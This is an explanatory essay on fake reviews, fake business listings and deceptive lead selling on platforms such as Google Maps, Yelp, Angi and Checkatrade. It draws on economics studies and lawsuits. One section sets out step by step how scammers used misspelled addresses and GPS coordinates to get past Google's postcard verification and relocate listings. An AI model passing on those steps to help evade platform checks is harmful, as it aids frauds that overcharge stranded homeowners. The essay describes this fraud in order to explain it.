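# Generative AI and the integrity of reputation systems in local service markets

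## How do people choose a local tradesperson online, and what makes that choice easy to corrupt?

A reputation system is the set of ratings, reviews, badges and rankings that a platform uses to show prospective customers how a business has treated past ones. These systems matter a good deal in local services, which nearby businesses provide in person, especially in the home, such as plumbing, locksmithing, moving and cleaning. Someone with a burst pipe and no plumber searches on a phone, sees a short list of businesses with star ratings, and calls one. The search is free for the customer, while the tradespeople pay for it in ways that depend on the kind of platform.

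### Who pays, and who may post a review

Google Maps and Yelp are open review sites, which try to list every business in an area and let the public rate them. A Google Maps listing is free for the business, and almost anybody can add a rating. Google's *Tips to get more reviews* asks only that reviewers sign in to a Google Account and describe a genuine experience, and forbids businesses to offer discounts or free goods in exchange for reviews. Google's *Reviews and ratings for Local Services providers* lists four steps for posting a review (search for the business, open its profile, go to the reviews, write and post), none of which involves an invoice or other evidence that a job took place.

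Google earns its money from advertising, which for many trades means Local Services Ads. These appear prominently when somebody searches for, say, an electrician. The advertiser pays for each lead, which is a customer's enquiry and contact details. Under Google's *How leads work*, a lead can be an answered call, a text message, a voicemail or a booking request. A missed call also counts if it comes during business hours and the caller stays on the line for more than 20 seconds.

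Yelp, an American site founded in 2004, also lists businesses for free and sells advertising to them. Yelp (2026) reported revenue of $1.46 billion for 2025, of which $948 million, nearly two thirds, came from advertising by service businesses. Yelp's software, unlike Google's, sorts reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended", and only the recommended ones count towards a business's average (Yelp, 2026). Of the roughly 22 million reviews written in 2025, Yelp recommended about 70% and did not recommend 17%. Its staff removed another 11%, and reviewers withdrew the rest. Some of the reviews that Yelp does not recommend presumably come from real customers. The share of genuine reviews that a detection method wrongly flags is its false positive rate, and a high rate can do the most harm to firms with few reviews.

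Lead sellers and marketplaces ask a homeowner to describe a job, then sell that enquiry to one or more tradespeople. The largest American example is Angi, which also owns the HomeAdvisor and Handy brands. It sells advertisements, leads and subscriptions to professionals in more than 500 categories, according to edgar.tools' *Angi Inc*. Angi's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that homeowners made about 3.5 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, which Angi turned into about 4.8 million leads for some 111,000 active professionals. That is around 1.4 leads per request, so a fair number of enquiries must reach more than one firm. Thumbtack, a competitor, lets professionals set up a profile for free and charges them for leads, with no subscription or commission, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

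Angi introduces homeowners to tradespeople and invites those who hire through it to leave a review. But Angi's *Reviews* also tells professionals to put a personal review link on invoices, business cards and social media, so customers Angi has never dealt with can leave reviews too. Angi says that an automated process verifies "many" reviews, which implies that it does not verify all of them.

Vetted directories check tradespeople and charge them to be listed. Checkatrade, the best-known in Britain, runs up to 12 checks on each tradesperson before accepting them as a member. Peters, in *How Checkatrade checks its tradespeople*, counts more than 48,000 members and lists the checks: identity, address, qualifications such as gas registration, county court judgments, bankruptcy, the history of the firm's directors, and whether Checkatrade has already expelled the person. Members pay a monthly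 fee but no joining fee. The rules for reviews are looser than the vetting. Reviewers must give their names, but anyone can review any tradesperson, member or not, if they have had a genuine experience with them in the last 12 months, even just a first phone call or a quote.

These categories overlap. Checkatrade's *Product Terms* include a pay-as-you-go plan with a fee per lead, and Google, which sells leads, also screens advertisers and shows a "Google Verified" badge beside those who pass. The categories are therefore better understood as three ways of earning money than as three sorts of company, and in all three the money comes from the businesses that the platform rates. This raises the worry that a platform will be lenient with businesses that pay it. Yelp says its software treats every business alike and that no employee can override it for a particular firm. Google has acknowledged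 in court papers that many consumers and businesses think it profits from fraud on Maps, and argued that this suspicion damages the company. Both points are reasonable, since a review site that nobody believes has little to sell to advertisers, but the conflict of interest remains.

### Why a good plumber is hard to recognise

A stranger's review is a better guide to a kettle than to a plumber. A factory makes thousands of identical kettles, so the review describes more or less the one that will arrive, and the buyer can test it in two minutes and send it back. A plumbing firm does a different job in every house, perhaps with a different employee each time, and the customer can't return a badly soldered joint.

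Customers also get very little practice at choosing a tradesperson. A household may need a locksmith once in ten years, and by then the last one may have retired or the family may have moved. The firm therefore has little repeat business to lose by treating a customer badly. Many of these calls are emergencies, and a person locked out at midnight does not collect three quotes. Yelp names locksmiths, garage door repair, roadside assistance and plumbing as the categories where people in urgent need are especially open to scams. Google's lawyers call such trades "duress verticals".

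Customers may not be able to judge a tradesperson's work even after it is done. Economists distinguish experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality the buyer learns by using them, from credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Much repair work is closer to a credence good, because the homeowner can see that the boiler is running again but not whether it needed the new part. This limits what even an honest review can convey. Customers can report that the engineer came on time, was polite and left the kitchen clean, but someone who unknowingly paid for a needless part may well leave five stars.

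Local service platforms also usually cannot tell whether a job took place, who did it or what it cost. An online shop takes the buyer's payment, so it can restrict reviews to people who bought the product. A local services platform usually introduces the customer to the tradesperson and then loses track of them. Google tells advertisers in *Getting started with Local Services Ads* that once an enquiry comes in, "the lead is yours to turn into a customer." The two parties agree a price by phone or on the doorstep, and the customer pays by card, cash or bank transfer. Checkatrade offers a payment service, but using it is optional.

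In the strict sense, a verified review is one that the platform accepts only with evidence that the job took place. Peters writes that Checkatrade confirms over 90% of its reviews by text message or phone call. This makes it harder for one person to post a hundred reviews, but it shows only that someone answers at a certain number, not that a tradesperson worked in their house. The lack of evidence hurts honest reviewers too. If a firm denies ever having met an angry customer, the platform has no record of the job to check, and Checkatrade advises reviewers to keep photographs and messages in case it asks for them.

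### How few fake reviews it takes

A fake review is one that does not reflect a real experience its named author had with the business. The number of fake reviews a firm would need to change its score depends on how the platform calculates that score. Google uses a simple average of all the ratings it has published for the business.

Suppose a firm has *n* genuine reviews with an average of *r* stars, and adds *f* fake five-star reviews. Its total number of stars is now *nr* + 5*f*, spread over *n* + *f* reviews. To find how many fakes bring the average up to a target *t*, set

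(*nr* + 5*f*) / (*n* + *f*) = *t*

and solve for *f*:

*f* = *n*(*t* − *r*) / (5 − *t*)

For a firm that starts at 3.8 stars, the formula gives these numbers of fakes:

| Genuine reviews | To reach 4.0 | To reach 4.5 | To reach 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 70 | 250 |
| 200 | 40 | 280 | 1,000 |

The number of fake five-star reviews a firm needs to raise its average grows in proportion to its number of genuine reviews. It also climbs steeply as the target nears five stars, because each added review is then barely above the average. The fake share of the profile doesn't depend on the firm's size. Going from 3.8 to 4.5 stars leaves a profile about 58% fake whether the firm began with 10 reviews or 200. But the larger firm's rating is harder to inflate because it takes 280 fake reviews rather than 14. An owner can get 14 from relatives and friends in a few weeks. For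 280, the owner more or less has to use a review broker, who sells fake reviews and finds the accounts that post them, and that many reviews give the platform much more to notice.

If a site screened reviews the way Yelp does and kept half of the fakes out of its average, the small firm would have to post 28 fakes instead of 14, which is still not many.

The same arithmetic applies to genuine reviews. An honest plumber with ten reviews and a 3.8 average needs 14 five-star reviews in a row to reach 4.5. Higher ratings bring in customers, so there is an obvious temptation to fake the reviews instead of waiting for them. The problem is worst for new firms. If a new firm's first review is one star, it needs seven five-star reviews to reach 4.5, while a dishonest rival with no customers can get a 5.0 the same day with one fake review. Bad reviews affect established firms much less. A single one-star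 review lowers the average of a firm with 200 reviews from 4.50 to 4.48, but that of a firm with ten reviews from 4.5 to about 4.2.

It takes fewer fake reviews to damage a good rating than to build one. The same algebra for fake one-star reviews gives *f* = *n*(*r* − *t*) / (*t* − 1), so lowering a ten-review firm from 4.5 to 3.8 takes three of them, while raising it from 3.8 to 4.5 takes 14 five-star reviews. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes scammers who post fake one-star reviews and then demand money to remove them, and says Google has upgraded its systems to stop such posts before they appear.

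A business can also inflate its visible rating by hiding or discouraging negative reviews, which is called review suppression. If the ten-review firm rated 3.8 in the earlier example has two one-star reviews and both disappear, the remaining eight average 4.5. The firm would need 14 invented five-star reviews to reach the same average, while suppression leaves only genuine reviews on the page.

### Fake reviews, fake listings and deceptive lead selling

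A fake review misrepresents what customers thought, whoever or whatever wrote it. An AI-written review, meaning one that a language model wrote wholly or partly, is therefore fake only if the experience it describes is fake. A real customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint has not faked anything. Yelp still forbids such help, so a review can break a platform's rules without being fake. A text detector estimates from wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. It does not establish whether a review reflects a real customer's experience, which is what people choosing a tradesperson care about.

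A fake listing is a map or directory entry for a business that does not exist at the stated place or is not what it claims to be. In deceptive lead selling, a company lies to tradespeople about the enquiries they are buying, as US regulators accused HomeAdvisor of doing, or misleads homeowners about who will turn up. Plenty of lead selling is open and legal. Google sells leads through its advertisements, though its terms bar lead generation companies from creating Business Profiles, its name for the entries on Maps.

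The three frauds work well together. In June 2023 Google sued Ethan QiQi Hu, a Los Angeles marketer, over a scheme that allegedly used all of them. The complaint, reprinted in Aaron Hall's *Google Maps Fake Listings & Reviews Lawsuit*, describes the scheme in unusual detail, though it contains Google's allegations rather than a court's findings.

According to Google, Hu's group invented businesses, built each one a website from a template and gave it an internet phone number with a local area code. Someone then posed as the owner on a video call with Google, using props. Within about two weeks in March 2022, the group presented the same tool bench as the premises of a garage door company in Los Angeles, a tree service in Houston and a plumber in Davis, California. After Google approved a listing, the group added reviews. Google counted more than 350 fraudulent profiles and at least 14,000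 fake reviews, about 40 per profile, nearly all with five stars. It traced these reviews to two actors in Bangladesh and Vietnam. Because the businesses had no genuine customers, *n* in the formula is zero and every fake review counts in full.

To show how fake listings make money, the complaint uses the hypothetical example of a woman in Los Angeles whose garage door will not open. She finds the invented garage door company, sees its five stars and local number, and calls. Her call goes to a different repair firm, which pays for the referral. That firm may do a decent job, but the reviews she relied on were not about it, and she never chose it. Hu allegedly offered such calls to plumbers in the Dallas area for a 10% cut, and advertised a listing for a nonexistent plumber in Monterey for sale at $1,000. He said the listing had brought in about 40 calls and five online enquiries the month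 before. If so, a buyer would have paid around $22 per enquiry in the first month and nothing afterwards, for as long as the listing stayed up.

Google brought a similar suit in 2025, after a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it. According to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*, the investigation turned up more than 10,000 illegitimate listings, some invented and others hijacked from real firms. The alleged network also sold five-star reviews, and the International Business Times reports that it sold customers' details as leads to legitimate businesses. Customers could fare much worse than the woman with the garage door. Google says that the person who arrived often demanded far more than the original quote, from people who were in no position to send them away.

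## Why do businesses buy fake reviews, and do they work?

A firm with ten reviews and a 3.8 average needs 14 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5. Whether the owner buys them depends on how much money the extra 0.7 stars would bring in and what happens if someone notices. Economists have studied both, but mostly for restaurants, hotels and Amazon products, which have better records than local services such as plumbing.

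### What a higher rating is worth

Restaurants with better ratings tend to earn more, but this is weak evidence that ratings raise revenue, since good food brings in both stars and customers. The economist Michael Luca addressed this problem by using the way Yelp rounded each average to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 showed three stars, while one averaging 3.26 showed three and a half, even though the two were practically the same. Luca compared restaurants just either side of such cutoffs, a method called a regression discontinuity design.

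In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Luca matched Yelp ratings to restaurant revenues from Washington State's Department of Revenue and found that one extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants. Diners presumably already know what to expect from a chain, so they learn little from its rating.

Suppose, for illustration, that the same figure held for a plumber who takes in $300,000 a year. Going from 3.8 to 4.5 stars would add 3.5 to 6.3%, or $10,500 to $18,900 a year. Spread over 14 fake reviews, that is $750 to $1,350 each. This is revenue, not profit, and a plumber who is already fully booked would gain much less. But even a tenth of that, $75 to $135 per review, is a lot for something that takes a few minutes to write.

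It is unclear whether star ratings matter more to a plumber than to a restaurant. Diners can look through the window, ask friends or remember their last visit, while people choosing a plumber often have only the profile to go on, which should make the rating count for more. But someone with water coming through the ceiling may call the first plumber listed without comparing ratings.

The best evidence from home services comes from *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues, 2020), a study of a large American platform where homeowners describe a job and professionals respond with quotes. Professionals could submit proof of an occupational licence, which the platform displayed once verified. The timing of verification had little to do with a professional's quality, so the researchers could compare how often customers hired similar bidders before and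 after the licence appeared. Displaying the licence hardly changed hiring rates, while ratings and prices mattered far more. A separate consumer survey gave similar results.

They also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher ratings or a greater chance that customers would use the platform again.

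There are two reasons to be careful with this. Homeowners who care about licensing may still ignore a licence badge because they wrongly assume that everyone on the platform has a licence. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of what licensing is meant to ensure, such as whether an electrician has earthed a circuit properly.

Still, the result matters a good deal for review fraud, because customers on this platform gave little weight to licences and relied on ratings. A licence is hard to fake because the platform or the customer can check it against a public register, but a dishonest firm can fake a rating with the help of a few relatives. The study did not measure fake reviews, and its customers had several quotes to compare, so the result may not apply to someone who is locked out and needs help immediately. But it is strong evidence that home-services customers pay at least some attention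 to ratings.

### Which businesses cheat

Researchers usually can't tell which reviews are fake, so they rely on indirect evidence. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a proxy for fake ones. They then looked at which restaurants had the most.

Filtered reviews were more extreme than the others, in both directions. Restaurants appeared more likely to cheat when they had a weak reputation, either because they had few reviews or because they had recently received bad ones. Chains cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more negative fake reviews, presumably from their rivals.

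Much of this could be an artefact of the filter. If Yelp's software tends to filter out reviewers with short histories, and small new restaurants attract more of them, then those restaurants will appear to cheat more even if they don't. Luca and Zervas addressed this partly by using data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation. Those owners had offered money for reviews, so their intent was clear, and the sting data supported the main results. I trust the pattern more than the 16% figure, which includes honest reviews that the software wrongly flagged and leaves out convincing fakes that it missed.

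*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor, a method that doesn't rely on a filter to detect fakes. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through it, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

The study examined whether the gap between the two sites was wider for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did. Comparing the sites alone would not be enough, because their users may have different tastes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one- and two-star reviews make up 12% of a hotel's total on TripAdvisor and 8% on Expedia, a gap of four points. A similar hotel elsewhere has a gap of one point. If the main difference between them is that the first stands next to a small independent hotel, fake reviews posted by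 that neighbour probably account for the extra three points.

Mayzlin and colleagues expected the strongest incentive at independent hotels whose owner has just one property, and the weakest at branded chain hotels whose owner has many. A scandal at one hotel can hurt the rest of its chain, and an owner with many hotels has more to lose. As expected, hotels with a high incentive to fake had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor. The effects were moderate. The researchers estimated that a small independent had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, when the average hotel had around 120 reviews on TripAdvisor.

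The method can't show whether a particular hotel faked reviews, and it misses any level of cheating common to all hotels. But two studies with different data and different weaknesses both found that small independents cheat more than chains, and that rivals post fake negative reviews of each other.

Most plumbers, locksmiths and cleaners are small independents with few reviews, the group with the strongest motive in both studies. The finding about rivals probably applies less well to these trades. A hotel may have only one or two real competitors on its street, so it can expect to win many of the guests it scares away from them. A plumber in a large city competes with perhaps a hundred others, and one who ruins a rival's rating shares the diverted customers with all the rest. Sabotage makes more sense in a small town with two locksmiths, or against a firm just above the attacker in the short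 list that a phone displays.

### What fake reviews do to sales

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) tracked purchases of fake reviews as they happened. Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private groups on Facebook and similar sites. They pay people to buy the product and leave a positive review, according to INFORMS's *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*. Because the reviewer does buy the item, the review passes any check that a purchase took place.

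The researchers manually recorded the products advertised in these groups, then tracked each one's ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales rank on Amazon. Sellers bought fake reviews for a wide variety of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings and sales ranks improved after a seller began recruiting reviewers, but the gains disappeared after about a month.

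A seller might buy reviews the same week it launches an advertising campaign, and the campaign could explain the extra sales. The published version of the study addresses this by using a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's review policy, which altered how well manipulation worked for reasons unrelated to any seller's plans. It concludes that rating manipulation has a large causal effect on sales.

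The short life of the gain may not carry over to local services. On Amazon, a poor product with a good rating sells quickly, and disappointed buyers soon pull the rating back down. A plumber does far fewer jobs. Take the firm with ten genuine reviews averaging 3.8 and 14 fakes, and suppose that new genuine reviews keep averaging 3.8. After *g* more of them, the firm's average still exceeds 3.8 by

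14 × (5 − 3.8) / (24 + *g*) = 16.8 / (24 + *g*)

At three genuine reviews a month, the rating takes six months (18 reviews) to fall from 4.5 to 4.2 and 20 months (60 reviews) to fall to 4.0. Customers often can't judge a repair, so many of those reviews will be better than the work deserved.

Readers do not seem to make up for this by being suspicious. Dezhi Yin and two co-authors ran five experiments between 2018 and 2023 in which participants sorted reviews into real and fake. The University of South Florida (2025), where Yin teaches, attributes the results to a "truth bias", a tendency to believe information unless there is strong evidence against it. The participants knew that some of the reviews might be fake, so a homeowner who skims a profile without that warning is probably even more trusting.

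Fake reviews can also help a business by raising its ranking, even if they persuade no one. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found that manipulated reviews in Apple's App Store, even negative ones, raised an app's sales ranking within a week. No comparable test exists for home services, and the result for negative reviews may not apply there. But Google says that the number of reviews and the rating both help a business's position in local results. A firm that buys 50 reviews may therefore be seen by more people and show them a better score.

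### Could a fake review be a sign of quality?

There is a respectable argument, based on how advertising works, that fake praise does little harm or even helps. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that a firm with a good product gains more from each first-time buyer, because that buyer comes back. Good firms can therefore afford to advertise more, so heavy advertising is a sign of quality even if the advertisements contain no information.

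Chrysanthos Dellarocas applied similar reasoning to online reviews in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (2006). Manipulation makes scores more informative if better firms do more of it, because it widens the gap between their scores and those of worse firms, and less informative if worse firms do more. In a model Dina Mayzlin published the same year, firms spend more on promoting their inferior products.

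Low-rated firms generally have more reason to buy fake reviews, because each one raises their average more. One more five-star review raises the average of a firm with *n* reviews and rating *r* by (5 − *r*) / (*n* + 1). With ten reviews, a 3.8-star firm gains 0.11 stars and a 4.8-star firm gains 0.02, so the same fake raises the worse firm's rating six times as much. For the better firm to buy more fakes, each new customer would have to be worth much more to it. Repeat business could make that true for a restaurant or a brand of shampoo, but it is much less likely for a locksmith.

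A good firm with no reviews has the best excuse for buying fakes, because it can't get customers without reviews or reviews without customers. A few fakes might bring in its first customers, whose honest praise would then take over. If most firms that buy fakes were like this, their ratings should hold up after they stop. But on Amazon, He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly. In the published version, the deterioration was worst among young products. Most of the sellers were evidently hiding poor quality, and although some must be good newcomers, customers can't tell which ones.

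The argument also needs readers who know that firms manipulate reviews and discount them accordingly, which fits badly with Yin's experiments.

### What happens to businesses that Yelp exposes

In October 2026, however, KRTV's *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) covered research from George Mason University suggesting that fake positive reviews can damage a business's reputation and lose it consumers' trust. A George Mason University notice (2026) from about five weeks earlier credits what appears to be the same work to Yi Cao, an accounting professor.

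The study examined the "Consumer Alert" banner that Yelp places prominently on the page of a business it suspects of manipulating reviews, usually for about 90 days. The headline is broader than the evidence, which covers only businesses that Yelp has publicly accused. The two results are compatible, because buying reviews can raise sales while nobody knows, as on Amazon, and badly hurt the firm once a warning appears on its page.

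Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, studied the same kind of warning on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor. They documented how much manipulation the flagged businesses had engaged in, and found that the alerts lower consumers' opinions of the business but improve their opinions of the platform. This gives platforms a commercial reason to expose cheating, which partly offsets the worry that they will be lenient with the businesses that pay them.

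This kind of alert probably works best on an established firm whose customers look it up on Yelp. It has less effect on a firm that gets its calls from Google, since those callers may never see the banner. A homeowner who needs a plumber in the fourth month, after the alert has ended, won't see it either. The alert can do almost nothing to someone like Hu, whose businesses were allegedly fake and had no reputation to protect, and who could replace a flagged listing with another.

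## How do fake business listings capture customers?

A fake listing makes money only if somebody calls it, so its creator needs it to appear near the customer, pass for an ordinary local firm and stay up as long as possible. Locksmiths are the best-documented case, largely because of *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017), in which computer scientists at the University of California San Diego and Google examined fake listings that Google had caught.

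### From the search to the doorstep

Google favours businesses close to the person searching, so scammers invent locksmiths in the customer's area. They don't need a real shop because locksmiths travel to the job. In one example from the study, the operator of a locksmith listed in Yadkinville, North Carolina, had verified the listing at a mailbox store in White Plains, New York. An operator can place dozens of such listings across a city, each of which is another chance to appear in a search. In the university's news release on the study, lead author Danny Huang says, "I might find seven listings for locksmiths in my neighborhood," and adds that none would be real (Patringenaru, 2017).

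The operator then gets an internet phone number with a local area code, which costs almost nothing and can ring anywhere in the world. About 91% of the fake locksmith listings in the United States used one, compared with 34% of the locksmith listings that Google had left up.

Calls to a fake listing go to a call centre, where an agent quotes a low price and passes the job to a local worker who may be unlicensed. The worker does the job, then demands far more than the quote. The scammer can quote a low price because nobody means to honour it, and the low price stops the caller from trying another firm. Complaining afterwards is difficult, since the firm's name is invented and its address belongs to someone else.

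The evidence for the last two steps is weaker than for the first two. The researchers had Google's records of addresses and phone numbers, but they call their evidence on call centres anecdotal and cite a 2016 *New York Times* article by David Segal for the doorstep demands. More recent lawsuits describe much the same practices.

### Getting past the postcard

Before a new listing could go live, Google mailed a postcard with a PIN to the business's address, and the owner had to enter the PIN. Huang and colleagues studied more than 100,000 listings that passed Google's checks and appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 but were later suspended for abuse. At least 40.3% were for trades that visit the customer. Locksmiths made up 25.7% of all the listings, and plumbers, electricians and other contractors made up another 14.6%.

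The simplest way to collect a verification postcard is to rent a mailbox. Among fake US listings verified by mail, 13% used the address of a UPS Store, a shipping chain that rents out mailboxes. A quarter used an address shared by at least ten listings, compared with 1% of the listings that Google left up. Some scammers also advertised "stay at home jobs" on Craigslist in which local residents would receive the postcards, though the researchers couldn't measure how common this was.

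A mailbox in New York should only have been good for listings in New York, but scammers found a way round this:

1. The operator typed an address that the postal service could read and Google's software could not, such as "123 Park St" with a lower-case L in place of the 1.
2. The postcard arrived anyway, and the operator entered the PIN.
3. Google could not place the address on its map, so it asked the operator for GPS coordinates. The operator supplied a point in, say, North Carolina.
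4. The operator then changed the street address to one that matched the coordinates.

Scammers could therefore verify locksmith listings at one mailbox and then move them anywhere in the country. Among fake locksmiths verified by mail, 80.4% changed ZIP code afterwards, compared with 9.7% of the locksmiths still active. About 10% of fake US listings also switched to an unrelated category after verification, for example from restaurant to locksmith, and three quarters of those became locksmiths. The researchers suspect that scammers expected less scrutiny if they first registered in a harmless category.

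Google could not simply ban shared addresses, because lawyers and accountants often share an office building. Where 11 to 100 listings had used the same verification address, about two thirds of them were legitimate as far as Google knew. Google instead limited the number of verification postcards it would send to one address and tightened the rules on changing a listing's address. Grundman and Thomas (2017), Google employees who co-wrote the study, report in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* that the number of fake listings fell by 70% from its peak in June 2015.

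Even before then, Google suspended fake listings a median of 8.6 days after they were created. But an operator who can create a hundred listings from a few mailboxes may not mind losing each of them that quickly.

### How many people saw a fake listing

The study's best-known figure is that fake listings received 0.5% of all impressions on Google Maps. An impression is one appearance of a listing in somebody's search results. The researchers also calculated what share of the listings in each category was fake on an average day. These are the figures for the United States:

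| Category | Share of listings that were fake | Share of impressions that went to fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 42.7% | 11.1% |
| Other contractors | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Movers and shippers | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Restaurants and other food | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| All categories | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Fake listings received 0.5% of impressions on Maps, and almost half of those (47.1%) went to food listings. The typical fraud there was to take over a real restaurant's profile and charge the owner a commission on orders, though diners still received their food. Locksmiths and other contractors together accounted for only 3.5% of the impressions that fakes received, or about 0.02% of all impressions on Maps.

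That tiny share covers all searches, including those for cafés and petrol stations, so it understates the risk to somebody who needs a locksmith. Nationwide, fake listings received 11.1% of impressions in locksmith searches. In New York City, 15.6% of the results were fake, and in West Harrison, a small suburb north of the city, 83.3% were. A small place may have only one or two genuine locksmiths, so a handful of fake ones could fill most of the list.

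Customers usually see several businesses at once, which further raises the odds of seeing a fake. If a phone shows three locksmiths and each is independently fake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or about 30% at the national rate and 40% at the New York rate. Fakes probably cluster in the same searches, so the true chance would be somewhat lower but still far above 0.5%.

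Google's ranking protected people to some extent. Fake listings made up 42.7% of locksmith listings but received only 11.1% of the impressions, so most must have ranked low in the results.

### The fakes that Google missed

Soon after the study came out, Mike Blumenthal, who blogs about local search, objected that it counts only the fakes Google caught. In *Spam In, Garbage Out*, he argues that fakes Google missed appear in the data as legitimate businesses, so 0.5% is the lowest possible estimate. He adds that the study's definition leaves out real businesses that break the rules by stuffing keywords into their names or buying reviews.

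Blumenthal's main evidence comes from San Diego, where Google introduced a stricter check for plumbers, called advanced verification, in November 2016, and 89% of the plumbing listings disappeared from view. He assumes that most of them were fake under Google's guidelines, and says that private research on locksmiths gave similar results.

The 89% probably overstates the share of fakes. Genuine plumbers who ignored the new paperwork, or failed it on a technicality, would presumably have disappeared along with the fakes. The check also came more than a year after the study period ended, so some of the listings may not have existed when the researchers collected their data. But these doubts hardly matter when San Diego's plumbers are compared with other contractors. Huang and colleagues put the share of fakes among American contractors other than locksmiths at 0.7%. If only one in ten of the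 San Diego plumbers who disappeared was fake, the share there would still be 8.9%, more than twelve times as high.

The study's 0.5% comes from Google's actual count of impressions. Only its figure for the share of listings that were fake assumes that people see every listing equally often. Blumenthal is therefore mistaken in another of his criticisms, that the study relies on this assumption even though scammers choose names that rank well.

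The researchers largely agree with Blumenthal that they cannot estimate how many fakes Google overlooked. They explain that checking a sample by hand would not help much, because Street View photographs may be out of date and can't confirm a suite number inside a building. To expose a deceptive locksmith, a researcher might have to call the number and hire whoever turned up. In Google's own announcement, Grundman and Thomas omit this qualification and state flatly that fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. Blumenthal criticizes this post most harshly.

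Other figures also cover only the fake listings that Google caught. Grundman and Thomas write that Google stops 85% of fake listings before they appear, but this is 85% of the fakes it eventually caught. If Google had missed one published fake for each one it suspended, the true rate would be about 73%. Likewise, the median life of 8.6 days is for listings that Google found, and the ones it never found lasted longer.

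### Fake listings since 2017

Google now publishes yearly totals of the fake business profiles it removes, and these have risen in recent years. Google told CBS News that the total was about 12 million for 2023, roughly a million more than the year before. *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025), written by a Google product director, reports more than 12 million for 2024, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026) gives more than 13 million for 2025.

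By comparison, Google must have caught fewer than 4 million fakes during the 16 months of the 2017 study, since published fakes numbered well under 600,000 and made up 15.3% of all attempts. The yearly rate therefore appears to have more than quadrupled. Scammers may be trying more often, Google may be catching more of them, or it may have changed what it counts. The definitions do seem to shift. For 2021, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps 2021 Blocked 100 Million Fraudulent & Abusive Edits & More* lists 7 million fake profiles removed and another 12 million stopped at creation, while the totals for 2023 and 2024 combine the two. None of these figures measures how likely a customer is to encounter a fake listing, which would require an updated version of the 2017 impression data.

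Google also sued in 2025 over more than 10,000 illegitimate listings. The suit names Yaniv Asayag, who owns Eagle Locksmith in Beltsville, Maryland, according to the International Business Times. Leader explains that the group impersonated real locksmiths to take over profiles that the owners had never claimed. The scammer then does not need to invent a business, because the name and history are genuine. Google told CBS News that some customers had dialled a real company, but a lead-generation service intercepted their calls and sent them to the scammers.

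Google filed the case in California on March 19, 2025 as a breach of contract, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). No judgment or settlement seems to have become public since. A different Google suit, against a man who allegedly sold fake reviews through a website, ended in August 2025 with a permanent injunction by default judgment, according to Mealey's *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (2025). In *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025), the trade magazine Locksmith Ledger hopes the Asayag suit will help, but complains that getting Google to remove scammers and list honest locksmiths correctly is as hard as fighting the scammers.

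The most detailed recent account of the scheme concerns Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company that the US government and the state of Illinois sued in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated the company and referred the case. The court has yet to rule on the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), but the company has admitted knowing that some of its reviews did not come from customers.

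The alleged operation applied the locksmith scheme to electricians, plumbers and heating engineers. The Department of Justice counts over 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps. Their names contained words people search for, such as "plumbing" or the name of a town. "Horton Electrical Service" listed the address of a donut shop in Sugar Land, Texas, and "Mason Heating & Air Conditioning" listed the address of a fountain in a town square in Illinois. The company used more than 7,600 phone numbers in over 250 area codes, and most calls went to agents overseas. When a Texan called Horton, someone in the Philippines answered as "Horton Electrical".

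Customers paid earlier than in the locksmith scheme. Agents promised a technician, typically within a three-hour window that day, and charged between $49 and $149 for the visit or for a year's membership. They often took card details during the call. The company looked for a local contractor only afterward, and often found nobody willing to do the job. It could therefore make money from a customer even if no one turned up.

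Some customers would have been better off if no technician had come. A Minnesota woman with a flooded basement paid over $370 for a sump pump repair, but the basement flooded again the next day. The company told her the visit had only been "diagnostic", and she paid another plumber $400 to replace the pump. An Illinois man found his basement wall hot and smoking shortly after a technician had worked on his thermostat.

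The government alleges that the company sold services to well over 100,000 people from 2018 onwards and took tens of millions of dollars. Spread across more than 15,000 profiles, that could be as few as seven paying customers each. A single fake listing earned little, which explains why the company allegedly made so many. The complaint includes a Google search from October 2025 that still showed one of the invented electricians, 20 months after the FTC first demanded information from the company.

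Google once relied on postcards to verify businesses, but by 2022 it was interviewing some owners by video. These interviews should stop a scammer who has only a rented mailbox, but Hu's group allegedly passed them using a tool bench. Tools are easy to get, so showing them on a video call is weak evidence that a business is real.

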